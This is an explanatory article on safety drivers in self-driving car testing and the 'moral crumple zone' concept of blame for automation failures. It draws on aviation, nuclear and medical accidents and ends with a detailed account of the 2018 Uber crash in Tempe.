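# Safety Drivers as a Moral Crumple Zone in Self-Driving Car Tests

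## What safety drivers do and why tests use them

A safety driver sits at the wheel of a self-driving vehicle during tests, watches how it drives and takes control when it goes wrong. Uber called its safety drivers "vehicle operators", Waymo calls them "specialists", and Californian regulators call them "autonomous vehicle test drivers".

The car drives itself for most of a shift. If it fails, the safety driver is the only person close enough to prevent a crash, and can be blamed if one happens. The best-known case is the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car with a safety driver in the seat struck and killed a pedestrian. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame when an automated system they had limited control over fails. Whether safety drivers fit this description depends a good deal on what their job consists of and on what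 it means to call someone responsible.

### Test vehicles, assisted cars and robotaxis

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that steer, brake and accelerate a vehicle without a person doing so. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the testing regulations that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in 2026, requires that the system can perform the whole "dynamic driving task", or that its makers are aiming for it to do so. Besides steering, braking and accelerating, this task includes watching the road, recognising objects and reacting to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others, but not choosing the destination. Every system also has an "operational design domain", the roads, speeds, weather and times of day for which its developers built it, and this can be narrow. According to California DMV's (2026) list of permits, the Chinese developer WeRide may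 test without a driver only in San Jose and Santa Clara, only by day, and at no more than 50 miles an hour.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and California counts only Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving systems. The lower levels include the driver-assistance features in cars sold to the public, such as cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead. The person at the wheel is still the driver, no matter how much of the steering these features do.

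The clearest difference between the vehicles is who handles a failure. In an assisted car, the driver is in charge the whole time and handles any failure. In a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel, the automated driving system must handle the failure itself and bring the car to a stable stop, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. People may help remotely. The California DMV distinguishes remote assistants, who give the vehicle guidance or a new goal, from remote drivers, who steer and brake in real time.

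A test vehicle with a safety driver falls between the two. Its developers are building a system that will not need a person, and under California's definition it is an autonomous test vehicle whether or not someone is monitoring it. But for now, the safety driver must respond if the system fails, and must be able to take over at any moment.

A safety driver is paid to supervise an unfinished self-driving car on a route that the company chose. The owner of an assisted car also sits behind a wheel that turns by itself and is supposed to be watching, so the two look much the same from the pavement. But the owner bought a finished product and is using it to get somewhere.

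### A shift at the wheel

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes in detail how safety drivers worked in one test, Uber's in Tempe. Uber required its operators to begin by inspecting the car inside and out and checking the sensors, the dashboard cameras, the off button, and the tablet computer they used to interact with the system. The system would start only on a route that Uber had already mapped, which in Tempe was an 11.2-mile loop. To start it, the operator pulled up a red knob on the centre console and pressed a silver button behind it. The car then changed lanes, overtook, turned and stopped at traffic lights on its own.

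The operator now had to monitor both the road and the system, intervene in an emergency, and report anything unusual through the tablet. Uber's procedures also told operators to keep their hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal so they could act fast. Operators also had to enforce some of the test's limits themselves. The software could prevent a start outside the mapped route, but the operator had to notice when the rain became too heavy.

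Takeover is the moment when the safety driver takes control from the automated driving system. In Uber's car, the driver could end automated driving at once by braking, steering, accelerating or pushing the red knob back down. The system could also give up control itself. Before the car left the mapped area, a sound alerted the driver. If the driver did nothing, a second alert followed and the car began to slow. A sensor error or computer fault could end automated driving abruptly, with no alert until it happened.

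In the case that matters most for safety, which neither of those handovers covers, every component is running normally but the software misjudges what is in front of the car. The operator has to spot the mistake by watching the road, decide that it is a mistake and not just odd driving, and act.

Under California's 2026 regulations, a test driver must have held a valid licence for three years, with a nearly clean record and no at-fault crash that injured anyone in that time, and must have had no conviction for driving under the influence of drink or drugs for ten years. The company must provide training, including practice in recovering from hazardous situations, and match the trainee's experience to the maturity of the system. The rules also bear directly on blame, because the California DMV requires the test driver to obey every traffic law "whether the vehicle is in autonomous mode or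 conventional mode", except where safety demands otherwise. If the software runs a red light and the driver does not brake in time, the software has caused the driver to breach that duty.

California has also for years required companies to report each "disengagement", when the safety driver takes control because of a technical failure or some other concern. Vehicles with testing permits covered more than 9 million miles on the state's public roads in the year to November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). That figure excludes simulation, private roads and anything below Level 3. The department warned against using the reports to compare companies, and in the same release it proposed to replace them with other measures. One is a count of hard braking, defined as any stop or slowing on a faster road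 that cuts the car's speed by at least 3 metres per second, at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for half a second or more. The change makes sense because a count of takeovers depends on how readily drivers intervene, and it misses the occasions when a driver should have taken over but did not.

### Why developers test on public roads, with a person in the car

Much of the development of a self-driving car happens off public roads. In simulation, engineers can replay a near miss thousands of times, with a faster pedestrian or a wetter road, without hurting anyone, but the simulation includes only what somebody thought to put into it. A closed track adds real tyres, brakes and glare, though the people who step into the car's path are following a script. Developers test on public roads to find situations they didn't anticipate. They normally combine all three methods. *Lucid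 Gravity Robotaxis Hit Bay Area Roads Without a Safety Driver* (De Boer, 2026) describes the Californian developer Nuro using large-scale simulation, closed courses and street driving together. Before testing on public roads in California, a company must test the vehicle under controlled conditions that resemble the intended roads as closely as practicable, and must reasonably conclude that it is safe to test there.

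A company may use safety drivers again when it brings a system already tested elsewhere to a new city. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, announced in October 2026 that it would come to Madrid. By then its system had learned from more than 300 million kilometres of driving and billions more in simulation. El Español's *Waymo llega a Madrid* (2026) reports that the company will still begin with people driving manually, then move to automated driving with trained specialists at the wheel, and only then remove the specialists, so that the system can adapt to local traffic and road conditions.

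Unexpected problems still occur once a service is running. According to LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban*, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November 2026, and California barred the company from the state's freeways. Waymo had already completed more than 20 million paid rides. It is harder to say how many miles would be enough to show that a system is safe, and that question is part of the argument over whether to expose the public to tests at all.

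Test cars carry a safety driver because everyone involved expects the self-driving system to fail. NTSB investigators wrote that Uber's system was developmental, with "expectations of failure", so the danger to the public depended on what other protection surrounded it. A safety driver is an unusually general form of protection because a person can respond to hazards that nobody has listed, while engineers can write rules only for hazards they know about. Each takeover also shows engineers where the software may have gone wrong.

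Tests also use safety drivers because the law can require them. California has required a human in the driver's seat of test vehicles since its programme began in 2014, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing with a Driver* (2020), unless the company has earned a driverless permit. Before applying for one, the maker of an ordinary car must log 50,000 miles of automated driving with a safety driver aboard. The maker of a heavy truck must log 500,000 miles, of which up to 400,000 may be driven in other states.

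The legal reason for having a safety driver sometimes has little to do with how well the car drives. Uber and the British company Wayve opened London's first robotaxi service in September 2026 with a human at the wheel of every car. According to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026), this is because the cars are licensed as private hire vehicles, which by law need a driver, and the companies did not use the separate permit for driverless services that Britain had introduced in May.

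### Who uses safety drivers in late 2026

In California, a safety driver may be an employee of the developer, a contractor or anyone else the developer authorises, and the developer certifies to the state that each driver is competent. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch investigation into injuries among test drivers, mentions contractors at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company.

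On 23 October 2026, 26 companies held California permits to test with a safety driver. The California DMV's list includes carmakers such as Nissan and Audi, the chipmakers Nvidia and Qualcomm, truck developers such as Aurora and Kodiak, and all the well-known robotaxi companies. A company with a permit may not have cars on the road in a given week. By early November, six companies could test with the driver's seat empty, and four had permission to deploy their vehicles beyond testing. Tesla is listed only among the companies that test with a driver. In Texas, where the rules are looser, Tesla sells rides with nobody at the wheel, and its registered fleet there grew from 42 vehicles in May to more than 1,500 in November, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026).

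Waymo's business is driverless rides, and it runs its paid service in more than 15 American cities, but it still uses safety drivers because it keeps entering new ones. In July 2026, it was about to withdraw its human supervisors in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver (Holt, *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*, 2026). That same month, it had specialists behind the wheel in Charlotte, where driverless trips for employees were to come next (WSOC-TV, *Specialists behind the wheel as Waymo tests driverless tech in Charlotte*, 2026). Its London cars also carry safety drivers, and public service there will start in 2027 at the earliest, according to Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* (2026).

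Other programmes are at different stages of the same process. Nuro, the carmaker Lucid and Uber began supervised testing of a joint robotaxi in December 2025 and removed the operators on 24 November 2026, in four towns south of San Francisco. Automated heavy trucks are at the first stage. California lifted its ban on them in 2026, and Dnistran's *Self-Driving Trucks Are Already Hitting The Road In California* reported in August that two companies had permits to test them, for now with a safety driver.

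### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose a test car is driving itself along a wet street at dusk. The software mistakes a reflection for an obstacle, and the car swerves into the cycle lane and knocks down a cyclist. The safety driver has been watching the road with both hands over the wheel and grabs it within half a second, but that is too late. It later emerges that a manager had cancelled the track tests that would have exposed the fault, to meet a deadline.

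Different parties are responsible in different senses. The faulty software and the decision to let it onto the street caused the injury. The manager deserves the blame, because software cannot deserve blame and the driver did the job as well as anyone could have. Legal liability, the duty to pay compensation or face a penalty, would probably fall on the company, whatever a court thought of the individuals. To ensure that there is money to claim, California requires each company that tests to show that it can meet judgments of $5 million. Several people also have to explain what happened, including the driver, who must answer to the police and the employer without being guilty of anything.

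If the driver in the same case had been reading a text message when the car swerved, the driver would deserve blame for neglecting the job. But the neglect would not have caused the injury, because an attentive driver would also have reacted too late. The manager would be no less to blame, and the cyclist's claim against the company would be just as good.

Public bodies separate these meanings more carefully than ordinary speech does. NTSB investigators look for the "probable cause" of an accident, their formal statement of why it happened. The board does not assign fault or blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. A finding that a safety driver's inattention was the probable cause of a crash therefore does not determine how much blame the driver deserves. Separate rules govern the duty to give an account. Since July 2026, police in California who see a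 self-driving vehicle apparently break a traffic law have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance. According to Inside Global Tech, the manufacturer then has 72 hours to respond. The notice requires an answer but does not establish guilt.

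## What a moral crumple zone is

Accident investigators and courts try to distinguish between cause, blame and liability. When people confuse them after an automated system fails, the person nearest the machine, who played some part in the accident, can end up with blame that belongs partly to others. Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone describes this outcome.

### The definition and the car analogy

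*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term for cases in which "responsibility for an action may be misattributed to a human actor" with limited control over the behaviour of an automated or autonomous system. Elish, an anthropologist then at the New York research institute Data & Society, took the image from car design. The front of a car folds in a collision and absorbs the force of the impact. She argues that the human operator of a complex automated system can similarly bear the brunt of the moral and legal responsibility when the system fails, whether or not anyone intended this.

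A car's crumple zone gives way to protect the driver, but in a moral crumple zone the person closest to the technology takes the blame, which in practice protects the technology's reputation. If everyone concludes that the operator was at fault, the design looks sound, and so do the decisions of the people who designed, bought and managed the machine. Elish counts these people among those shielded. Their control is harder to see than the operator's because they exercised it through the machine, perhaps years before the accident.

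The word "misattributed" builds a moral judgement into the definition. Anyone who calls an operator a moral crumple zone is claiming that the operator was blamed unfairly, and still has to show who had control and how much. The definition also assumes that the operator had some control. A passenger asleep in the back of a robotaxi has none, so blaming the passenger for a crash would be wrong, but the term would not apply.

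### From autopilot lawsuits to a general idea

The idea grew out of research on aviation. In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, Elish and Hwang (2015) studied how American courts and regulators dealt with autopilots as they took over more of the flying. The press had long described autopilots as replacements for the crew. In 1916 a *New York Times* headline announced a device that made airships "foolproof", and in 1947 an American military aircraft crossed the Atlantic guided by punched cards while its crew, according to *Time*, played cards and read books. Because autopilots were doing so much of the work, Elish and Hwang expected the designers to take on more of the liability when flights went wrong.

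This mostly did not happen. In a 1975 case, a small plane crashed in the turbulent wake of a large jet, and the court held the pilot at fault for leaving the autopilot off, because it would have corrected for the turbulence. In a 1962 case, an airliner flew into a mountain, and the plaintiff argued that the crew had switched off the autopilot without knowing it because the switch had no guard. The manufacturer won because its manual warned about the switch. Manufacturers sometimes lost, as when a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against Piper Aircraft over an autopilot that malfunctioned as it disengaged. But such verdicts depend on physical evidence, which a crash often destroys.

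These rulings rest on a federal regulation that makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft. It applies whether the pilot uses the autopilot, misuses it, ignores it or acts on faulty information from it. Courts treated drivers the same way. In 1969 Milton Packin, a New Jersey motorist, contested a speeding ticket, arguing that the cruise control had been driving. The court replied that a driver who hands a task to a device is still responsible for that task.

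Elish and Hwang called the operator a "liability sponge", who takes on the liability for actions spread across a whole system. They suggested that pilot error is "the most convenient explanation for all parties except the pilot". They also predicted that liability for driverless cars would fall on the operator, "or rather, overseer", even as advertisements described the cars as driving themselves.

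The lawsuits support only part of this. The defendant in the early cases was typically the airline, not the pilot. After an autopilot malfunction caused a sudden manoeuvre that injured a passenger, a Californian appeal court required American Airlines to prove that the cause was unknown and unpreventable. Rulings like this kept liability with the aircraft's operator rather than the autopilot's manufacturer, but they did not ruin individual pilots.

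The focus on the person is clearer in accident reports. After both engines of a Lockheed Electra failed shortly after take-off in 1934, federal investigators named the pilot's failure to try the right fuel tank as the probable cause. In the same report, they noted that the fuel gauge had not worked properly and that supervisors had put the plane into service without finding out how much fuel it used.

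Elish presented the broader concept on 1 April 2016 at We Robot, a law and robotics conference in Miami. The abstract, in University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, uses "liability sponges" and "moral crumple zones" interchangeably for the same people, and includes automated warfare among the cases. In June she presented the idea to a general audience in Slate's *Letting Autopilot Off the Hook* (2016), where she described pilots as "largely totemic humans" who take the blame. The 2019 journal article left out warfare and opened with the Tempe crash, which had happened since.

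### Three Mile Island

The oldest of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut itself down and backup systems started, as designed. But a relief valve that had opened to release pressure failed to close, and cooling water drained out through it. Replacement water could not get in because somebody had left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this.

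The operators faced a mass of alarms and had no gauge that directly showed how much cooling water remained, so they had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and turned off the remaining emergency pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to an account that blames only them. Managers had known about problems with the pipe for weeks and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. They had also told workers to test valves and document the tests in a way that cut corners and saved money. The designers had built a highly automated plant that made it hard for its operators to see what it was doing.

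Press coverage followed the statements of the plant's management, the state governor's office and the nuclear regulator. Two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press story in May opened with operators who could not tell what was happening in the reactor, and mentioned only at the end that control rooms were often poorly designed. The presidential commission under John Kemeny found systemic problems and called for better control-room design. But it also wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident to a minor incident if there had been no human failures. Twenty years later, a journalist said in a television documentary that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone.

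That last claim may well be true, but the core would probably also have survived if the tank reading had been right, or if a manager had stopped the reactor to fix the pipe. When an accident has several necessary causes, the facts of the accident don't determine which one the headlines name. Elish gives less evidence about the coverage than about the accident itself. She quotes a few headlines and one documentary, and does not count how many stories blamed whom. That evidence shows that the story of operator error circulated widely and lasted, but not that most people believed it.

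### Air France Flight 447

Elish has called the loss of Air France Flight 447 the clearest example of a moral crumple zone. The aircraft, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked its pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot cannot work without airspeed readings, so it disengaged and returned control to the pilots.

The flight computers also switched from what Airbus calls Normal Law to Alternate Law. In Normal Law, the computers override any command that would make the plane stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the plane up. In Alternate Law, the pilots lose that protection.

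One of the two junior pilots pulled back on the stick, and the nose rose. The wings should have met the air at an angle of about 3 degrees, and a stall would begin at about 10. The angle reached 23 degrees and later 41. Every pilot learns to recover from a stall by pointing the nose down, and the plane still had more than 30,000 feet in which to do it. But neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and for a time one pushed forward while the other pulled back.

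The stall warnings made matters worse. At extreme angles, the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the reading became valid again and the warning resumed. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze, killing all 228 people aboard.

French investigators concluded that the chain of events began with the frozen tubes and ended with the crew's responses, and that training and the design of the aircraft's feedback also contributed. American news reports led with the crew's loss of "cognitive control", a phrase from the French report. CNN waited until the second half of its story to report that Airbus already knew these tubes could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane. When Airbus introduced the related A320 in the 1980s, an aviation expert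 told a newspaper that the plane's computers would protect everyone aboard from "any dumb moves by the pilot".

Elish's most original point about the crash is that, under the American certification guidance she cites, an autopilot works correctly as long as the pilot gets a set time to take control when it fails. Elish and Hwang give that time as three seconds after the pilot recognises a malfunction while climbing, cruising or descending, and one second while manoeuvring or approaching to land. They knew of no study that supported either number.

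Regulators thus approve the autopilot as a piece of equipment, but in flight it works together with the pilot. If that joint operation fails while the autopilot meets its specification, the failure can only be attributed to the pilot. The guidance covers smaller aircraft, not airliners like the A330, so it illustrates the principle but did not apply to Flight 447.

The latest court ruling differs sharply from the early headlines. In 2023 a French court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter, finding that the companies had made mistakes but that nobody had proved the mistakes caused the crash. On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeal court convicted both. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026), the court held them "solely and entirely responsible" and imposed the maximum fine of 225,000 euros each. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec,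 said the lower court had overlooked the "causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred".

Both companies, which had blamed pilot error, said they would appeal. AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) cites the agency's earlier finding that Airbus had known of problems with this type of tube since at least 2002.

Madec's reasoning is close to Elish's, since both consider the pilots' errors in light of what other people had done beforehand. But the court goes further than Elish by holding the companies solely responsible. That leaves the pilots with no share of the responsibility, which is hard to reconcile with the investigators' account of what the crew did. The case also suggests that blame can eventually shift away from the people in a moral crumple zone, although here the pilots were already dead and the shift took seventeen years.

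### The Therac-25, where blame reached the machine

Elish does not think every automated system produces a moral crumple zone, and she offers the Therac-25 as a case in which none formed. The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed what the operator could see.

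On 21 March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. It was a common slip, and she corrected it within seconds. But she typed so fast that one part of the software registered her correction but another missed it. This left the machine with settings for two different kinds of beam, while the screen showed that the beam was ready.

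She started the treatment, and the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. The display showed that the patient had received only 6 of the 202 units she had requested. Since the machine often paused for trivial reasons, she pressed the key to proceed. She could not see or hear the patient in the shielded room because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. His prescribed dose was 180 rads, and later simulations estimated that he received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months after the treatment.

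Three weeks after this accident, the same fault killed another patient treated by the same operator. This time she remembered exactly what she had typed, and she and the hospital's physicist worked at the keyboard until they could reproduce Malfunction 54 at will. In June 1986 a *New York Times* headline attributed the overdoses to a "Computer Mistake".

Events in the year before that headline complicate the example. When a hospital in Yakima, Washington, asked about a patient's burns, AECL replied that neither a machine malfunction nor operator error could have caused them. Hospital staff considered the patient's heating pad as a cause and finally recorded the cause as unknown. After the first accident in Tyler, the company's engineers suggested an electrical fault. For months, the machine's reputation survived without any operator being blamed. Shielding the machine and blaming the person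 usually go together in Elish's account, but either can happen without the other.

The headline "Computer Mistake" also gives an incomplete account of who was responsible. The older Therac-20 contained the same software error, but it had independent protective circuits that stopped the beam, so the error only blew fuses. AECL had decided not to duplicate all of those safeguards in the Therac-25 and to rely more on software. Leveson and Turner warn that attributing an accident to a single cause is usually a serious mistake. Blaming the computer obscures the role of the people who made that decision about as much as blaming an operator does.

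### When a crumple zone forms

Elish compares the Therac-25 with the other two accidents and identifies some conditions that make a moral crumple zone likely to form. One is sudden publicity. People look for someone to blame in the first days after a dramatic accident, before investigators have reported, and press coverage establishes an account of what happened early on. News of the Therac-25 accidents spread slowly. Elish says they became public nearly two years after the first overdose, but Leveson and Turner's timeline puts the headline just over one year after it. Her point still holds, because the US Food and Drug Administration had declared the machine defective seven weeks before the headline.

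A second condition is the operator's position. At Three Mile Island, the operators knew something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it. The pilots of Flight 447 had enough information in principle, but the aircraft's design and their own training made it hard to use. Both crews therefore looked as though they could have prevented a disaster but failed to.

Elish says the Therac-25 operator could not have known about the overdose unless a patient complained of pain. The contrast she draws is less clear than she suggests, because the operator in Tyler saw an error message and pressed the key that fired the beam again. A hostile reporter could have presented that as human error.

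The last condition is that the automation worked as designed. The Therac-25's did not. According to Elish, the automated systems at Three Mile Island and on Flight 447 behaved as their designers intended after some other part had failed. When people can't find a malfunction in the automation, they blame the operator.

The cases suggest that whether anyone can reproduce the failure is also a factor, though Elish does not list it. The physicist and operator in Tyler could repeat the failure until the manufacturer had to believe them, which survivors of a plane crash can seldom do.

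These conditions rest on three accidents that Elish chose to illustrate an idea, so they are better read as hypotheses than as findings. Safety drivers appear to meet them. A fatal crash on a public street makes the news within hours, the driver is in plain view and has a brake pedal, and the software may have worked as designed.

### Scapegoats, sponges, gaps and many hands

A scapegoat also takes blame that belongs to others, but usually because somebody has picked a victim. Elish argues that a moral crumple zone comes from how people have arranged a system, such as a rule that makes the pilot responsible for everything, a certificate that covers only the equipment, or a control room with missing gauges. Honest managers could run such a system and still leave the operator with the blame. A company can stop scapegoating by behaving better after an accident, but to remove a moral crumple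 zone it has to change the job or the rules beforehand.

The terms "liability sponge" and "liability sink" refer to legal liability. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) uses "liability sink" for a person who absorbs legal liability because the nearest operator is often the easiest to sue, and "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs moral blame. One of its examples is a doctor who risks bearing all the liability for following an AI system's wrong recommendation.

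Elish's own definition covers both moral and legal responsibility, so this division is neater than hers, but it is useful because the two can fall on different parties. If an airline pays the damages while newspapers blame the captain, the airline is the sponge and the captain is in the moral crumple zone.

In philosophy, a responsibility gap arises when nobody can fairly answer for what a machine does. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that this can happen when a machine learns and changes its behaviour in use, because its makers and operators may be unable to predict what it will do. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. He concluded that it is wrong to send a robot to war if neither the programmer, the commanding officer nor the machine can justly bear responsibility for a war crime it commits.

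Matthias and Sparrow asked who deserves blame and worried that the answer might be nobody. Elish asks who actually gets blamed. She writes that her concept explains how operators can come to "absorb" responsibility when gaps arise, not why the gaps arise. A gap may encourage a moral crumple zone, since people dislike a death for which no one answers, but a crumple zone can form without one. At Three Mile Island, many people had something to answer for, including the managers who kept the reactor running, and the operators still took much of the blame.

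Helen Nissenbaum described the problem of many hands in computing in 1996. When dozens of programmers, managers and suppliers contribute to a system, each contribution is small and no individual seems accountable for the result. In a moral crumple zone, by contrast, the blame falls on one person. The same accident can involve both, because the one visible person stands out more when nobody can trace the many other contributors.

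Nissenbaum's example of the problem of many hands, the Therac-25, shows that the problem can exist without a moral crumple zone. She listed the habit of blaming the computer as a separate barrier to accountability. People who do this use the machine to avoid blame, which is the opposite of what Elish describes.

An article on AIhub argues that Elish's concept leaves out the fact that the people blamed for a failure have also been correcting the system all along, while the system gets credit for the resulting reliability. This applies closely to safety drivers, because a takeover that prevents a crash makes no news and the public hears about a driver only when the driver fails.

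### Testing a case

Elish's definition and cases imply a three-part test, though she does not state one herself. A person serves as a moral crumple zone if they had limited control over what the system did, they received more blame than that control warranted, and the excess blame shielded people who had more control by drawing attention or penalties away from them.

Suppose a test car swerves into a cycle lane after a manager has cancelled the track tests that would have revealed the fault. If prosecutors charge the attentive safety driver and stop investigating the company, the case passes all three parts. If the driver was texting, and people treat that as the whole explanation and don't ask about the cancelled tests, the driver is still in a moral crumple zone, because a person can be at fault and also carry other people's blame.

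Other versions of the case do not involve a moral crumple zone. A driver who switched off the system and steered at the cyclist had full control. If the public condemns the driver too harshly but the courts also pursue the manager in full, the driver is treated unjustly, but nobody else escapes blame as a result.

"Limited" is the hardest part of the definition to apply because Elish offers no measure of it, and her cases involve several different limits. The reactor operators lacked information, while the pilots had lost practice at flying by hand and could not feel each other's movements on the controls. Porter and colleagues help by separating two conditions. In their account, a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if that person could practically have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences.

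They add that the answers will often be matters of degree. That leaves no common scale for comparing control with blame, so people who agree on every fact of an accident may still disagree about whether the blame was excessive. For safety drivers, much depends on what an attentive person can do in the seconds available, and on how much blame remains once that is clear.

The concept's scope is also uncertain. When Google first published the accident record of its self-driving test cars in 2015, it attributed none of the 12 accidents to its car. Ten were rear-end collisions. Elish suggested in Slate that the cars may have driven more cautiously than the people behind them expected, in which case those drivers were blamed for a failure they only partly controlled. She had no evidence from the individual crashes, but if she was right, a moral crumple zone can include someone who never agreed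 to work with the machine.

Elish's wording on intent has changed. In the 2016 abstract, she describes a human component "intended to bear the brunt" of the penalties, though she adds that this can happen by accident. Her 2019 article drops "intended" and keeps "accidentally or intentionally". In the later version, a moral crumple zone can exist with or without intent, and the operator suffers the same blame either way. Intent should still affect how we judge the company. An employer that puts a person in the driver's seat partly to have someone to blame has done something worse than one that never thought about blame, but Elish does not say how to tell them apart.

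Elish studies how people perceive blame, mainly in the United States, and leaves theories of legal liability aside. VentureBeat's *When AI hurts people, who is held responsible?* describes work by the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who asks what happens if negligence law demands more care than a human working with a machine can manage. Elish still expects public perceptions to reach the courts, through press coverage and official accident reports. These perceptions may also keep cases out of court, because people who blame themselves for an accident may never use their legal rights.

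## The Tempe crash of 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday, 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, a suburb of Phoenix, Arizona. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed ‘The Voice’ just before deadly Arizona crash* (2018), hers was the first death involving a self-driving vehicle. The car was a Volvo XC90 SUV to which Uber had added its own sensors and automated driving system. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, 44, was alone in the car.

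Few fatal crashes leave as much evidence as this one. The car recorded what its sensors detected and how the software classified it, and separate cameras filmed the road and the driver. NTSB investigators could therefore reconstruct the last few seconds before the impact to the tenth of a second.

Vasquez was on her second lap of Uber's test loop, and the system had been driving for about 19 minutes. Street lamps lit the dry road, and the speed limit was 45 mph. Herzberg was crossing from a wide central reservation on the car's left, where decorative brickwork looked like a footpath. Signs there prohibited crossing, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet further on. She wore a dark coat, and her bicycle had no wheel reflectors. A test later found methamphetamine in her blood at a level the board considered a strong sign of impairment.

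### How the software misjudged Herzberg's path

Uber's car detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead. The system tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
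| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
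| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its classification and previous positions. But whenever the classification changed, the software ignored the previous positions. Without a record of movement, it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was.

A continuous record of Herzberg's positions would have shown that she was walking across the road. Even when the software kept one classification long enough to build up a record, it expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along that lane. It therefore predicted that she would move up the road beside the car, not into its path.

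The design also did not account for people who cross away from a crosswalk. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, explains that the software did not assign such people a "goal" of crossing. It could still predict their path from their measured speed, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. The investigators are not entirely consistent about why it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. They attribute the failure to the lack of a crosswalk, but they also write that the software could identify pedestrians and just didn't expect them to jaywalk.

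Uber knew that people crossed roads this way, but its software was not designed to anticipate it. The company trained its safety drivers on a closed course with motorised dummies, in exercises that covered jaywalkers. Vasquez and her colleagues told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers on the road. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

### Action suppression

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software registered an object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it to the right. Three-tenths of a second later, Herzberg was too far across the lane for that plan to work, and the system registered an emergency for the first time. Uber had designed it to wait one second at this point, a pause called "action suppression".

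Uber defined an emergency by how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision. The threshold was a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared (0.71 times the acceleration due to gravity), or a change in deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. During the pause, the system held back its braking while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, or until the safety driver took over. It did not alert the driver. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

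After the pause, the car braked as hard as those limits allowed if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, but did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe. The car therefore braked more gently in the worst emergencies than in moderate ones, and relied on the driver to intervene.

In Tempe, the pause ended and the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, when Herzberg was less than 4 metres from the car. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after. She had looked up about a second before impact, so she was probably reacting to the sight of Herzberg rather than to the alert. The car had slowed from 45 mph only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

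Uber's limits on braking, as well as the pause, prevented the car from braking effectively. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the pause began. Stopping in that distance would have taken a deceleration of about 8.4 metres per second squared, which the car could achieve but Uber did not allow. The limit on how quickly braking could build up mattered even more. At 5 metres per second cubed, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach Uber's maximum deceleration, so if it had started braking immediately, it would still have hit Herzberg at roughly 35 mph.

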